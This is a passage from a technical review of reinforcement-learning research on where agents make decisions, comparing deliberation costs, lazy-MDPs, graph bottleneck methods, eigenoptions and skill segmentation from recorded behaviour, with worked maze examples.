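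In the simpler of two versions, the advantage comes from task reward alone, which gives the same fixed margin that Bacon and colleagues used. In the other, the values also include future charges, so the agent takes into account the later stops its present choice will lead to.

The deliberation cost can help move stops from corridors to junctions. In the maze with four ends, an option for the wrong dead end has zero advantage in the first corridor once it reliably stops at the junction. The cost then makes the option less likely to stop in the corridor, but it still stops at the junction if the wrong turn would lose more than η. Until the option has learned to stop at the junction, a small cost may not keep it from stopping in the corridor.

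Harb and colleagues trained agents on four Atari games and mapped where the options stopped in one of them, Amidar, where the player covers a grid of narrow paths while avoiding enemies. Without the cost, the options eventually stopped at every step. With it, each option ran for many steps and stopped at certain intersections, which they call "key decision points". This is encouraging, but the evidence is a picture of the agent's path in a game that consists almost entirely of corridors and intersections. The picture also doesn't show whether the options would have acted differently at the intersections where they stopped.

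Finding a good cost takes trial and error. In the game Hero, the simpler version scored 2,625 with no cost, 20,100 with a cost of 0.02 and 13,490 with a cost of 0.03. The same cost has less effect in a game with larger rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that a deliberation cost can speed up learning but may leave the agent with a worse policy than it could have had. Ammoura and colleagues replace the fixed cost with one based on the difference in value between the current option and its best alternative, so the pressure to stay with the current option varies from state to state.

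### Paying to override a default

An agent doesn't need options to pay for its decisions. Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy-MDPs*, give it a default policy, π̄, and one additional action, the lazy action, which lets the default choose the next move. The lazy action is free, and every other action costs η:

r₊(s,a) = r(s,a) − η for an ordinary action,

r₊(s,lazy) = Σ_a π̄(a|s) r(s,a).

The result is another Markov decision process, so standard learning algorithms work on it without modification. The agent learns both what to do and when to make a new decision.

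Let Q(s,a) be the value of choosing action a, after subtracting the present charge and all later ones. If the default happens to take the same action, the agent gets the same future without the present charge. Deferring is therefore worth the default's average Q plus η, and the agent should take control only when

max_a Q(s,a) − Σ_a π̄(a|s) Q(s,a) > η.

Jacq and colleagues call the left-hand side the lazy-gap. It measures how much the agent gains in that state by choosing the best action instead of leaving the move to the default. (One corollary in the paper prints the condition the wrong way round, but the proof has it right.)

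Suppose the lazy-gap is 0.02 in a corridor and 0.5 at a junction, and taking control costs 0.1. Taking control then gains a net 0.4 at the junction but loses 0.08 in the corridor. The agent takes control only at the junction, so the map marks only the junction. With the same gaps, the map would mark both places at a cost of 0.01 and neither at a cost of 0.6.

The agent also incurs the penalty at every step where it overrides the default. If the corridor has ten cells and the gains add up, overriding the default in all of them gains 0.2 but incurs a total penalty of 1. An agent with a deliberation cost could instead incur 0.1 once, for choosing an option that makes all ten moves. A lazy-MDP can therefore show no decisions in a corridor even though overriding the default all the way along it would make a noticeable difference.

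### Raising the cost

In practice the gaps change with the cost, because they include charges the agent expects to incur later. One example is the four-end maze with a reward of 1 in the far-right dead end, no discounting, and a default that walks forward in corridors and turns at random at junctions. At the junction before the reward, the correct turn is worth 1 more than the wrong one, so the lazy-gap is always 0.5. At the first junction, the correct turn leads to a place where the agent may be charged again. If it is, the turn is worth only 1 − η and the gap is (1 − η)/2.

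| Cost | Gap at first junction | Gap at second junction | Where the agent acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.5 | Both |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.5 | Second only |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Neither |

The first junction is no longer marked once the cost exceeds one third, although both junctions have the same option information. The junction on the left is never marked, because neither of its arms leads to the reward.

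Jacq and colleagues work out the range of charges that produces a useful map. The upper limit is the largest lazy-gap under the default's own values, 0.5 in this maze, and a researcher can estimate it before training the agent. Below the lower limit, the agent acts in every state. The lower limit is harder to estimate because deferring can lengthen the route and so lead to more charges. Suppose deferring in a corridor cell loses 0.02 in task reward and adds half a step on average. An agent that acts everywhere else avoids one charge by deferring there but incurs half a charge for the added travel, so it keeps acting in that cell until the charge per decision reaches 0.04.

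The researchers calculated the best policy for decision costs of 0.008, 0.02 and 0.05 in a four-room grid where the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a treasure. The default policy moved at random. As the cost rose, the agent took control in fewer states, until it did so only to pass between rooms or reach the treasure.

An agent that learns by trial and error may not find these states. In a version of the grid with a distracting apple worth 0.1, a learning agent with a penalty of 0.05 for each decision never took control. With a penalty of 0.03 it eventually found the treasure, while agents with no penalty mostly settled for the apple. A blank map can therefore mean that the agent never discovered what its actions could achieve.

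*Timing is Everything* (Mguni, Sootla and colleagues, 2022) studies problems where each action has a cost, such as burning fuel or trading shares. In its method, LICRA, one policy proposes an action and a second decides whether to carry it out or do nothing. The agent should act when the value of acting, minus its cost, is at least the value of doing nothing. In one test, a car lost reward for driving too slowly in any of three zones, with a different penalty in each. As the cost of accelerating or braking rose, the agent prioritized the zone with the highest penalty. LICRA can also limit the total number of actions by adding the number remaining to the state. Acting in a given place might then be worthwhile when ten actions remain but not when only one does, so a map of where the agent should act would also need to show how many actions remain.

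### Fewer decisions without a charge

An agent can also learn to decide less often without a penalty for each decision. In *Towards TempoRL* (Biedenkapp, Rajan and colleagues, 2020), the agent chooses an action and how many times to repeat it. In a small grid with a cliff, the shortest path has 16 steps but needs only three decisions: go up three times, right ten times and down three times. Averaged over training, this agent made 5.2 decisions per run, compared with 27.9 for a standard agent under the same exploration schedule. *TempoRL* (2021) extends the method to neural networks.

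After about 6,000 episodes, however, the number of decisions began to rise again. By then the agent had learned that repeating an action once or several times led to the same reward, and the program broke such ties at random. Even a tiny penalty per decision would have broken the ties in favour of the longest repetition.

These decision points also differ from decision states. In a corridor with a bend, every option turns the same way, so the option information at the bend is zero. But the agent has to choose a new action there, which TempoRL counts as a decision. Jacq and colleagues add that a TempoRL agent never hands control to an independent policy, so its decisions don't show where control makes a large difference to the outcome.

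### What taking control explains

Jacq and colleagues argue that the states where a lazy agent overrides the default, together with its actions there, explain its advantage over the default. This is true of the overrides as a group, because the agent and the default behave identically everywhere else, so any difference in their expected reward must come from the overrides. But the total gain doesn't divide neatly among the individual states. In the grid with the treasure, picking up the key is useful only because the agent later opens the door. Jacq and colleagues also distinguish their kind of interpretability from an explanation of why the agent acts as it does.

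They looked for the same pattern in Atari games, again with a random default. In Breakout, the agent took control only shortly before it had to hit the ball with its paddle. In Bowling, it took control while preparing to throw and deferred once the ball was rolling, when its actions no longer had any effect. In Ms Pacman, it mostly deferred, but acted to escape ghosts, pick up power-ups or collect several bonuses in a row. The Bowling result is particularly convincing because the rules of the game make clear when an action can matter. For the other games, the evidence is a few frames that the researchers selected and found intuitive.

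The agents often played about as well as a standard agent while choosing few of their own moves. In Gravitar, one got almost the same score while choosing less than 10% of its moves. In Zaxxon, an agent reached 80% of the standard score while choosing less than 30%. These results, averaged over three training runs, show that random moves are often good enough, but not that people could identify the important moves from the map.

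Jacq and colleagues also compared the lazy-gap with two simpler measures in the treasure grid. The difference between the best and second-best actions highlighted every state on the best route equally. The difference between the best and worst actions mostly reflected how close the agent was to the reward. The lazy-gap picked out the key, the doors and the treasure.

### The reward and the default behind the map

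All these methods need a reward. Without one, no action is worth more than any other, so every lazy-gap is zero and the agent defers everywhere. The location of the reward also affects which states are marked. If it were in the far-left dead end of the maze, the left junction would be marked as important instead of the right one. The methods of Modhe and colleagues avoid this dependence on reward.

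A lazy-MDP's map also depends on the default policy, which someone has to supply. Jacq and colleagues demonstrate this with a grid where the agent has to cross three rivers by narrow bridges. The reward is −100 for falling into the water and 1 for reaching the goal. The default policy is perfect on land and moves at random on the bridges, and the agent takes control only on the bridges. The result confirms the theory, but the designer chose where the default would make mistakes. If the default also crossed the bridges perfectly, the map would be blank, although the bridges would be just as dangerous.

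Different defaults therefore support different conclusions. If the agent defers to a random default, the state is probably unimportant, because a random move is good enough there. If the agent overrides a nearly perfect default, the state is probably important, because even an occasional mistake there would lose too much reward. Jacq and colleagues also used half-trained agents as defaults in 60 Atari games. A map of those overrides would show where the half-trained agent needed correcting, which may not be where the game is hardest.

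*Let it Cook* (2026), which trains agents to wait whenever waiting loses them no reward, has a similar example. In a cooking task, a handwritten policy stands idle while soup cooks for 18 steps, and an agent trained to add waits to that policy learned to wait for 15 steps there. An agent that learned the whole task itself didn't take the 15-step wait. In a related coffee task, such an agent used the brewing time to fetch sugar.

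Calculating option information doesn't require a hand-designed default, because the agent's own options supply one. A junction where half the options turn left and half turn right is therefore marked as a decision state, whereas a lazy-MDP whose default always turns right would not mark it when the reward is to the right.

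## Junctions and bottlenecks in a map of the environment

Option information depends on which options the agent has, and the lazy-gap depends on a reward and a default policy. An older family of methods instead starts from how the environment's states connect. These methods represent the environment as a graph, with a point for each state and an arrow from it to every state the agent can reach in one action. The graph shows when a doorway is the only link between two rooms, whatever the agent's task. Researchers call such a state a bottleneck state. They usually train one option for each bottleneck, which takes the agent there and then ends, so a reader can name the option after its destination.

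However, the methods define bottlenecks differently and so pick out different states. A T-shaped maze of eight cells illustrates the differences. It has a stem of three cells, a junction and two arms of two cells each. The agent starts at the bottom of the stem, and its two options lead to the ends of the arms. The only decision state is the junction, where the option information is 1 bit.

### Diverse density

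McGovern and Barto (2001), in *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density*, look for states that the agent visits on successful runs and not on unsuccessful ones. Klissarov and colleagues give the score as

DD(s) = Π P(s ∈ τ) × Π [1 − P(s ∈ τ)],

where the first product covers the successful runs, the second covers the unsuccessful ones, and P(s ∈ τ) is the share of run τ that the agent spends in s. The method needs both kinds of run and returns the states that score above a threshold.

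Suppose the reward is at the end of the right arm, and the agent has made one run to each arm, visiting six cells each time. The junction scores 1/6 × 5/6 = 0.14, because the failed run crossed it too. Each of the two cells in the right arm scores 1/6 × 1 = 0.17. The method therefore ranks the cells just after the choice above the cell where the agent makes it.

Diverse density depends on reward, since only a goal separates successful runs from failed ones, and the agent must reach that goal before the method can begin. According to Klissarov and colleagues, Stolle and Precup (2002) removed the need for failed runs by looking for states that recur across many tasks. In the T-maze with a goal in each arm, however, every run crosses all three stem cells as well as the junction, so frequency alone can't distinguish the junction from the stem.

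### Cutting the graph

*Q-Cut* (Menache, Mannor and Shimkin, 2002) treats the graph as a network of pipes. The program takes a record of the agent's moves, a source state and a target state. It gives each arrow a capacity, which is the share of the agent's visits to the state at the arrow's tail that led directly to the state at its head. It then finds the set of arrows with the smallest total capacity whose removal would leave no route from source to target, and returns the states that those arrows enter.

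Suppose the source is the bottom of the T-maze's stem, the target is the end of the right arm, and the agent has moved at random. Half its moves from a cell in the middle of a corridor go forward, but only a third of its moves from the junction go right, so the minimum cut lies between the junction and the right arm. Q-Cut therefore marks the first cell of the right arm, one step past the decision state. If the target were in the left arm, it would mark the first cell of that arm instead.

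Many cuts are of no use, such as one that separates a single corner from the rest of a room. To avoid these, Menache and colleagues keep a cut only if its quality,

|N_s| × |N_t| / A(N_s,N_t),

is above a threshold. Here |N_s| and |N_t| are the numbers of states on the two sides and A(N_s,N_t) is the number of arrows between them. For a quick comparison, count each two-way link once. If the agent has visited 200 cells, a single doorway between equal halves scores 100 × 100 / 1 = 10,000. Cutting off a corner with two neighbours scores 1 × 199 / 2, or about 100.

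In two-room grids, options from Q-Cut noticeably sped up learning within two or three episodes, compared with about 25 for McGovern and Barto's method, according to Menache and colleagues. The Q-Cut test wasn't reward-free either, because it used the goal as the target, but the procedure also works with targets chosen in other ways, such as by distance. Computation time is another limitation, since the time for one cut grows with the cube of the number of states.

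A single cut of the whole map can also miss places that matter locally. Şimşek and Barto (2004), in *Using Relative Novelty to Identify Useful Temporal Abstractions in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the exit of a house matters to a person inside, but a cut through everywhere that person can go may not include it. Menache and colleagues partly address this by cutting each resulting piece again. Evans and Şimşek (2023), in *Creating Multi-Level Skill Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning*, divide the graph at several scales and train skills at each. In an office building, for example, one level of skills might move the agent between rooms and the next between floors.

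### Relative novelty

Şimşek and Barto's 2004 method doesn't build a graph. It looks for what they call access states, which let the agent into a region it otherwise has trouble reaching. A state the agent has recently visited n times has a novelty of 1/√n. For a group of states, n is the average number of visits. A state's relative novelty is the novelty of that state and those visited after it, divided by the novelty of those visited just before it. If the agent has visited the earlier states 16 times on average and is seeing the later ones for the first time, the relative novelty is 1 divided by 1/4, or 4.

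A single high score could be an accident, so the program counts how often high scores occur. In a two-room grid, Şimşek and Barto found scores above 2 on 7.1% of the agent's visits to the doorway and 0.56% of its visits to other cells. Under the rule they derived from these rates, a state with 100 visits becomes a subgoal if at least 7 of its scores are high, and a state with 1,000 visits needs at least 30.

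The method uses no reward, and its computation per step doesn't grow with the number of states. But someone has to set the threshold using a map whose access states are already known. Şimşek and Barto set it on the two-room grid and then tested the method on the same grid, as they acknowledge. It found the doorway in 25 of 30 runs, and 96% of its subgoals were within two steps of the doorway. In a grid of six rooms, with the same settings, it returned an average of 15.3 subgoals per run. Of these, 30% were doorways, 24% were one step from a doorway, and the remaining 46% were farther away. The options still made the agent learn much faster, but a person reading the subgoals as a map would have to explain several in ordinary parts of rooms.

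### Betweenness and the T-maze

Şimşek and Barto (2008), in *Skill characterization based on betweenness*, later proposed a definition that doesn't depend on where the agent has recently been. The betweenness of a state v is

b(v) = Σ w_st σ_st(v)/σ_st.

The sum runs over all pairs of a starting state s and a destination t, neither of which is v. σ_st is the number of shortest paths from s to t, σ_st(v) is the number of those that pass through v, and w_st is a weight for the pair. With equal weights, betweenness measures how often a state lies on shortest paths between other states. The subgoals are the states that score higher than their immediate neighbours.

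The T-maze has only one shortest path between any two cells, so the calculation is just a matter of counting pairs. Removing the junction leaves groups of three, two and two cells. The pairs that it separates number 3 × 2 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 16. Removing the top cell of the stem separates the two cells below from the five beyond, which makes 2 × 5 = 10 pairs. (The formula counts each pair in both directions, which doubles every score without changing the order.)

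| Cell | Betweenness | Goals whose route uses it | Option information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of stem | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Middle of stem | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Top of stem | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Junction | 16 | 2 | 1 bit |
| First cell of each arm | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| End of each arm | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Goyal and colleagues used a T-shaped maze, with the start at the bottom and a goal at each end of the crossbar, to argue that bottlenecks are too common to make good subgoals. They wrote that every state in this maze is a bottleneck but only the junction is a decision state. This is correct if a bottleneck is any state whose removal cuts a route from the start to a goal, because each goal has only one route to it. (The start and the two goals count only because runs begin or end there.) But if only local peaks count as bottlenecks, the junction is the only bottleneck as well as the only decision state.

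The agreement depends on including routes that the agent in their example never takes, such as from one arm to the other. If the routes from the start to the two goals have weight 1 and all others have weight 0, the junction and the upper two stem cells each score 2, so none of them stands out. In their experiments, Şimşek and Barto also accepted states that tied with a neighbour, so all three would become subgoals. Goyal and colleagues' objection therefore partly holds when betweenness covers only the agent's own task.

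Lengthening the stem can also move the bottleneck to a cell where the agent has nothing to decide. With a stem of ten cells, the junction separates 44 pairs, but the cell just below it separates 9 × 5 = 45. The only peak is now three cells before the junction, where seven cells lie on each side and the score is 49. The decision state is still the junction, since both options walk straight up the stem and part there.

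The shift is smaller at doorways. In Şimşek and Barto's two-room grid, the peaks are the cells on either side of the doorway, which score slightly higher than the doorway itself. If each room has 25 cells, the doorway separates 25 × 25 = 625 pairs of cells. A cell next to it separates 24 × 26 = 624 pairs, but also lies on some shortest paths within its own room. Van Dijk's maps of goal information also peaked in front of doorways, but for a different reason.

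Betweenness also works where a cut fails. In one grid, all the cells are connected normally, but the penalty for crossing the darker ones is 100 times as large, so the gaps between them act like doorways. Betweenness peaks in these gaps because the graph's edges are weighted by the penalties, whereas a method that uses only connections finds no weak link to cut. In noughts and crosses, the highest-scoring position lets the agent set up a fork, which threatens to win in two ways at once. Nine other peaks also allow a fork. A player would immediately recognise the shared idea, but the program returned ten separate board positions, and Şimşek and Barto had to group them into a single skill themselves.

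They also compared agents using betweenness skills with agents using the same number of skills for randomly chosen states. In two grids and a simulated playroom, the random skills sometimes helped, but much less than the betweenness skills. This is good evidence that the location of the subgoals affects learning.

The main drawback is that computing betweenness requires the whole graph. On an unweighted graph, the computing time grows with the number of states times the number of connections. Şimşek and Barto therefore tried a version that needs less computation, in which an agent wandered at random for 40,000 steps and built a new small graph every 1,000 steps. A state became a subgoal if it appeared in at least ten of these graphs and was a betweenness peak in at least a fifth of them. They present this as a proof of concept.

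### Eigenoptions

Spectral methods describe the whole graph with a matrix and use the matrix's eigenvectors. Let A be a matrix with a 1 for every pair of neighbouring states, and D a matrix with each state's number of neighbours on the diagonal. The simplest graph Laplacian is D − A, and Klissarov and colleagues give a version that also adjusts for the number of neighbours. An eigenvector of D − A assigns a number to every state. The eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue has the same value everywhere and so gives no directions, but the next few change gradually across the map.

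In the T-maze, the second eigenvector of D − A is 1.00, 0.76 and 0.33 going up the stem, −0.18 at the junction, and −0.41 and −0.54 along each arm. Its sign changes between the stem and the junction, which splits the maze into groups of three and five cells. A program can use such a split to look for bottlenecks. Eigenoptions, which Machado and colleagues introduced in 2017, use the numbers differently. For a move from s to s′, the agent receives the reward

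r(s,s′) = e(s′) − e(s),

where e is the eigenvector. The option stops where no action promises any further reward.

The option for the second eigenvector takes the agent to the bottom of the stem and stops. Reversing all the signs gives an equally valid eigenvector, whose option takes the agent to the end of an arm. The third eigenvector is zero on the stem and at the junction, rises along one arm and falls along the other. It and its reverse give a separate option for each arm. All these options end at dead ends rather than at the junction. But the options for the two arms follow the same path up the stem and separate at the junction, so calculating their option information would identify the junction as a decision state. An environment's graph could therefore be used to generate options, and the information measure could be used to find where they differ.

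A matrix with a row for every state is impractical in a large environment. Klissarov and colleagues describe neural networks that estimate the eigenvectors from experience. The networks give similar numbers to observations that are close together in time, while keeping the eigenvectors distinct. Researchers have used these estimates to learn options in 3D navigation and Atari games. Most such methods assume that the agent can sample every part of the environment equally, so in practice they have to extend the region the agent covers step by step. The options also lack the clear end points they had in the T-maze. Because the networks' value estimates are unreliable, options often stop at random, for example with the same probability at every step.

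The latest work they report mostly continues in this direction. Theophilou and Şimşek (2025) add visit counts to the Laplacian, which improves exploration in small environments and copes better with asymmetric ones, such as those with one-way passages. Tse and colleagues (2025) use a matrix that takes reward into account, so their options explore differently around areas of negative reward. Tse and Machado (2026) propose estimating this matrix's main eigenvector with a neural network. Shehmar and colleagues (2026) and Chandrasekar and Machado (2026) extend Laplacian options to continuous control tasks. Klissarov and colleagues credit spectral methods with better exploration and transfer, but don't list interpretability among the benefits.

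### Doorways without decisions, corners without doors

Suppose an agent always starts in the western of two rooms and all its options end in the eastern one. The doorway is the only link between the rooms, so cutting the graph there separates them. But the agent walks through it in the same direction under every option, so the doorway's option information is zero. If the options lead to different parts of the eastern room, the decision states are beyond the door, where the paths split.

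Decision states can also occur without a bottleneck, as in the empty grid of Modhe and colleagues. Because the graph doesn't depend on the options, two agents with quite different options in the same maze have the same map of bottlenecks, which can't explain why they behave differently. By contrast, the transition states in *Grounding subgoals in information transitions* depend on the set of goals as well as the graph.

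How far an agent can see also affects where its decision states lie. Modhe and colleagues give the example of a room's corner, which need not be a bottleneck because it opens up no new region. To an agent that sees only nearby cells, most of a large room looks the same, and a corner may be the first place where it can tell where it is and choose a direction. Their method marked some corners in its maps of four rooms and a maze, but it often left out a corner next to a marked intersection, probably because the agent had already chosen its route. The corner example is plausible, but a high score at a corner could also reflect the agent's need for its memory.

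*DS-VIC* also tested whether corners and doorways are useful subgoals in general. In the series of six large rooms, Modhe and colleagues gave one agent a bonus for visiting every corner and doorway. It reached the goal 81.3% of the time, less often than agents given bonuses based on visit counts alone (88.4%) or option information (92.6%) in the same set of experiments. The option-information scores must therefore be more selective than a list of every corner and doorway. But the experiment didn't include bonuses based on cuts or betweenness, which are also selective, so it can't show whether decision states guide exploration better than bottlenecks do.

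## Finding switch points in recorded behaviour

A map of bottlenecks doesn't show what an agent does when it reaches one. Other methods start from behaviour, either recorded runs or a network that has already learned to act. Klissarov and colleagues treat recorded data as a separate source of options, alongside an agent's own experience and large pretrained models. Most of these methods receive no reward labels. They divide each run into segments, whose boundaries are meant to mark where the behaviour changes.

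But as with TempoRL, a change in behaviour doesn't always mark a choice. An agent has to change its action at a bend in a corridor, even though it has only one way to go. At a crossroads, it may carry straight on and keep the same action, although it could have turned. A method for finding decision states should mark the crossroads but not the bend.

### Grouping moments that look alike

Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, start from recorded runs of partly trained agents. A neural network reads the states and actions and replaces each moment with the nearest entry in a codebook of 16 or 128 codes. Training adjusts the codes so that they help to predict the states that follow. The program then draws a graph with a point for each code and gives the link from code i to code j the weight

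w_ij = Count(c_i → c_j) + λ‖c_i − c_j‖²,

where the count is how often one code follows the other, as a normalised frequency. Spectral clustering, which uses eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, collects strongly linked codes into groups. Each group is a behaviour, and the agent switches behaviour whenever its code moves to another group.

To explain a single action, the program trains a separate imitator for each behaviour, using the stretches that belong to that behaviour. It then attributes the action to the behaviour whose imitator reproduces it most closely.

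In Seaquest, the groups include moving left, moving right, moving down and refilling oxygen. These are easy to interpret, but they describe activities rather than decisions. An agent would change groups when it rounded a bend, but could stay in the same group when it went straight over a crossroads. The imitators don't solve this, because if one behaviour is "moving left" and another is "moving right", knowing the behaviour reveals the action almost everywhere. Option information calculated from them would therefore be high even in a corridor that the agent walks in both directions.

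The evidence for readability is also weak. Rishav and colleagues tuned λ to get clusters that people could interpret, then judged interpretability themselves. Five of the twelve clusters from a grid with lava have descriptions that mention exploration, which they attribute to the recorded agents' poor training. They found one other cluster hard to verify by eye.

The printed formula also has a problem, probably a sign error. Its second term is meant to keep similar codes together, but it adds more weight the further apart two codes are. With λ at 0.4, it adds 0.8 for two codes at a squared distance of 2 and nothing for two identical codes. Anyone repeating the work should check the formula against the published program.

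### Boundaries that shorten the description

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Options via Compression*, place boundaries where they make a recording cheaper to describe. Their method, LOVE, learns three things together from unlabelled runs: a policy for each skill, a rule for when a skill stops, and a network that labels each stretch of a recording with a skill. Given the skills, someone could rebuild a run from the labels alone, because each skill supplies its own actions until it stops. An efficient code spends −log₂ p(z) bits on a skill z that makes up a share p(z) of all labels. The average length of the description is therefore

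L = n × H(z),

where n is the average number of skills in a run and H(z) is the entropy of the labels. Training minimises L while requiring the skills to reproduce the recorded actions well.

Earlier methods had only the second requirement, which barely constrains where the boundaries go. Either one skill per action or one skill per run can reproduce a recording perfectly.

Suppose every recorded run fetches a key and then opens a door. With a separate skill for each activity, a run needs two labels of 1 bit each. With one skill for both, it needs a single label, which takes 0 bits because it is always the same. Compression therefore removes the boundary between two activities when one always follows the other. It also places no boundary at a bend in a corridor, because a skill's actions depend on the state as well as the label, so the same skill can be used before and after the turn.

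Jiang and colleagues tested this on a 10-by-10 grid where an agent has to collect objects in a given order. A search program produced 2,000 demonstrations with three objects each. The researchers compared the learned boundaries with the moments when the agent had just picked up an object.

| Method | Share of its boundaries that were correct | Share of correct boundaries found |
|---|---|---|
| DDO, without compression | 0.19 | 1.00 |
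| VTA, without compression | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| DDO with a minimum skill length | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| VTA with a minimum skill length | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| LOVE | 0.90 | 0.94 |

DDO and VTA found nearly every correct boundary only because they put one after almost every action. Each skill LOVE learned consisted of walking to an object and picking it up. Walking and picking up are different activities, but LOVE put no boundary between them, as expected from the argument about the key and the door.

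LOVE also puts no boundary at a junction on the way to an object, since the label already determines the turn. It marks where a description needs a new label, and the option may not affect the action until several steps later. For example, if the next object could be either of two at the far end of the same corridor, LOVE puts the boundary at the previous pick-up, but the decision state is at the end of the corridor.

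The formula doesn't fully explain why the boundaries fall where they do. With ten equally common objects, three labels take 3 × log₂ 10 = 10.0 bits. If the three objects are always different, there are 720 possible orders, and with a separate skill for each order, one label would take only log₂ 720 = 9.5 bits. With unlimited skills, using one skill for each kind of run never takes more bits than using several shorter ones. The program probably doesn't do this because it allows only a fixed number of skills and so many would be hard to learn. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they count the length of the message but not the length of the model needed to decode it. *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* (2024), which adds a similar compression term, approximates the model's length by capping the size of the skill library.

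The same gap appears in the maze with four ends. Encoding a run takes 2 bits with the four long options and 5 bits with the six short ones, which need two labels per run at an entropy of 2.5 bits each. But two reusable skills, "left at the next junction" and "right at the next junction", also take 2 bits per run. Compression alone therefore gives no reason to prefer a reader's list of destinations over a list of turns.

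LOVE's skills helped the agent learn. LOVE was the only method tested that achieved high returns when the agent had to collect five objects and received a reward only at the end. On tasks with three objects, however, DDO with a minimum skill length learned about as fast as LOVE, although its skills stopped at seemingly random places. Skills can therefore speed up learning without having meaningful boundaries. The benefit also depends on the task. *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (2024) reports that agents with LOVE's skills needed less than a thousandth of the usual experience in two environments, but 64% in a sliding-tile puzzle and 73% in a small Rubik's cube, both of which have solutions that are harder to compress.

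### A switch inside a sequence model

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) first train a network to predict the next action and observation in recordings of expert agents, much as a language model predicts the next word. They then use this network to look for boundaries in the behaviour. The experts visit coloured locations in a set order, either moving through a grid or controlling a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. The recordings contain no rewards and no labels for the locations.

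The researchers then freeze this model and add a second network, the metacontroller, which alters the model's internal activity halfway through its layers. At each step the metacontroller proposes a new code z̃_t, and a gate β_t between 0 and 1 determines how much of it to use:

z_t = β_t z̃_t + (1 − β_t) z_{t−1}.

With the gate at 0, the old code stays in force. With the gate at 1, the new code replaces it, so the gate works like an option's termination condition. Training minimises

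Σ_t [−ln p(a_t|o_{1:t}, z_{1:t}) + α D(N(μ_t,Σ_t) ‖ N(0,I))],

where the first term measures how badly the steered model predicts the recorded action, and the second measures how far the distribution of proposed codes lies from a fixed normal distribution. InfoBot and the method of Modhe and colleagues use nearly the same penalty. Here, a closed gate discards the proposal, so the metacontroller can avoid the penalty at that step by proposing codes from the fixed distribution. It has to pay only when it opens the gate to let new information in.

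After training, the gate was almost always near 0 or 1, though the objective doesn't directly reward this. It opened when the expert had reached one location and set off for the next. Kobayashi and colleagues call the match "essentially perfect" and illustrate it with plots of individual runs. The gate stays closed while the ant moves its joints and steers around walls, so one code lasts for the whole journey to a location.

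The boundaries depend on the frozen model as much as on the recordings. When the researchers trained both networks together, the gate usually opened only at the very start, so a single code covered the entire run. Freezing the model prevented this over a wide range of α. The researchers conclude that the model had already learned to represent the separate destinations through ordinary prediction, and a simple classifier could indeed identify the current destination from the model's internal activity.

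They also trained an agent to choose the codes on longer tasks, which put the locations in new orders and gave one reward at the end. Random actions from the pretrained model solved such a task about once in a million attempts, too rarely for standard training to work. The agent that chose codes reached a high success rate, while a version that had to switch at every step failed. This is strong evidence that the learned switches are useful in these tasks. Kobayashi and colleagues caution that the tasks were built for the experiment and contain a hierarchy for the method to find.

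### The demonstrator's goals

The task fixes the order of the locations before the expert moves, so an expert that reaches the blue location and sets off for the red one only appears to be making a choice. The same is true of the search program in the experiments with LOVE, which received a list of objects. In both cases, the boundaries mark the ends of items on a predetermined list, and only an observer who hasn't seen the list is uncertain about what comes next.

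The metacontroller also receives the whole recording during training, including what happens after each switch. It can show that the run went to the red location next, but not when the demonstrator chose that location. A demonstrator that planned the whole route in advance could produce the same recording as one that chose its next destination at each location.

Demonstrations make the result easier to read because the recorded agents were pursuing goals that the researchers had chosen and could name, so the learned stretches match descriptions such as "go to blue". But the demonstrations, like InfoBot's list of goals, also determine which differences the program can find. If every demonstrator turns left at a junction, the recordings don't show that turning right was possible.

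Recordings of less purposeful behaviour are less helpful for finding switch points. Jiang and colleagues warn that skills learned from general datasets may reproduce noisy or unhelpful habits, and the many exploration groups that Rishav and colleagues found are an example.

### States needed to rebuild a route

*Learning World Graphs to Accelerate Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Shang, Trott and colleagues, 2019) uses recordings of the agent's own exploration of a maze. They include random walks and short trips to nearby goals, with a bonus for going where the program predicts the agent's actions poorly.

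The program hides most of the states in each run and tries to rebuild the full action sequence from the rest. It always keeps the first and last states, and a penalty holds the number of other visible states near a target. For each state, it learns how often keeping that state helps. The 20% that help most often become pivotal states, the nodes of a graph used to plan routes.

A bend between two kept cells adds little, because a network that has learned the maze's layout can infer the turn. A junction may also add little. If two routes lead round a pillar and rejoin, the junction lies on both, so only a cell on one of the routes shows which way the agent went. The most informative cells can therefore lie just beyond the junction, as they did for diverse density in the T-maze. The 20% quota also applies whatever the layout, so even a single winding corridor would have pivotal states.

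Shang and colleagues want landmarks ("pivotal states") that together represent the world, rather than turning points in individual runs. They tested these against the same number of random states. In a medium-sized maze with a key and a locked door, agents that used pivotal states as subgoals succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 1% for agents that used random states. When the agents could also follow the graph's routes, they succeeded 76% of the time with pivotal states and 79% with random states. The choice of landmarks therefore made a large difference only when agents couldn't follow the routes, though each figure averages only three training runs.

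### Splitting a trained network

A trained policy can contain reusable parts even if it wasn't trained to have options. *Unveiling Options with Neural Decomposition* (Alikhasi and Lelis, 2024) extracts such parts from small networks whose hidden units output either zero (off) or a linear function of their input (on). Fixing units as off or on leaves a simpler network that is also a policy. A network with d hidden units has 3^d of these sub-policies, since each unit can be fixed off, fixed on or left free. The networks in the experiments have six hidden units and so 729 sub-policies.

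The program turns each sub-policy into options by running it for a fixed number of steps: one option for one step, another for two, and so on. It then adds options one at a time, keeping those that most reduce the Levin loss, the expected number of steps a randomly acting agent needs before it happens to reproduce a successful run. For a run of length T that takes M decisions, the loss is

T × (number of actions + number of options)^M.

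Each added option gives the agent more choices at each decision but may reduce the number of decisions it makes. In one run through a grid of four rooms, the learned options cut the number of decisions from 39 to 10. With three actions and no options, 39 decisions allow 3^39, or about 4 × 10^18, possible sequences. With five options added to the three actions, ten decisions allow 8^10, or about a billion. To avoid options that fit only one task, the program tests the options from each network on runs from other tasks.

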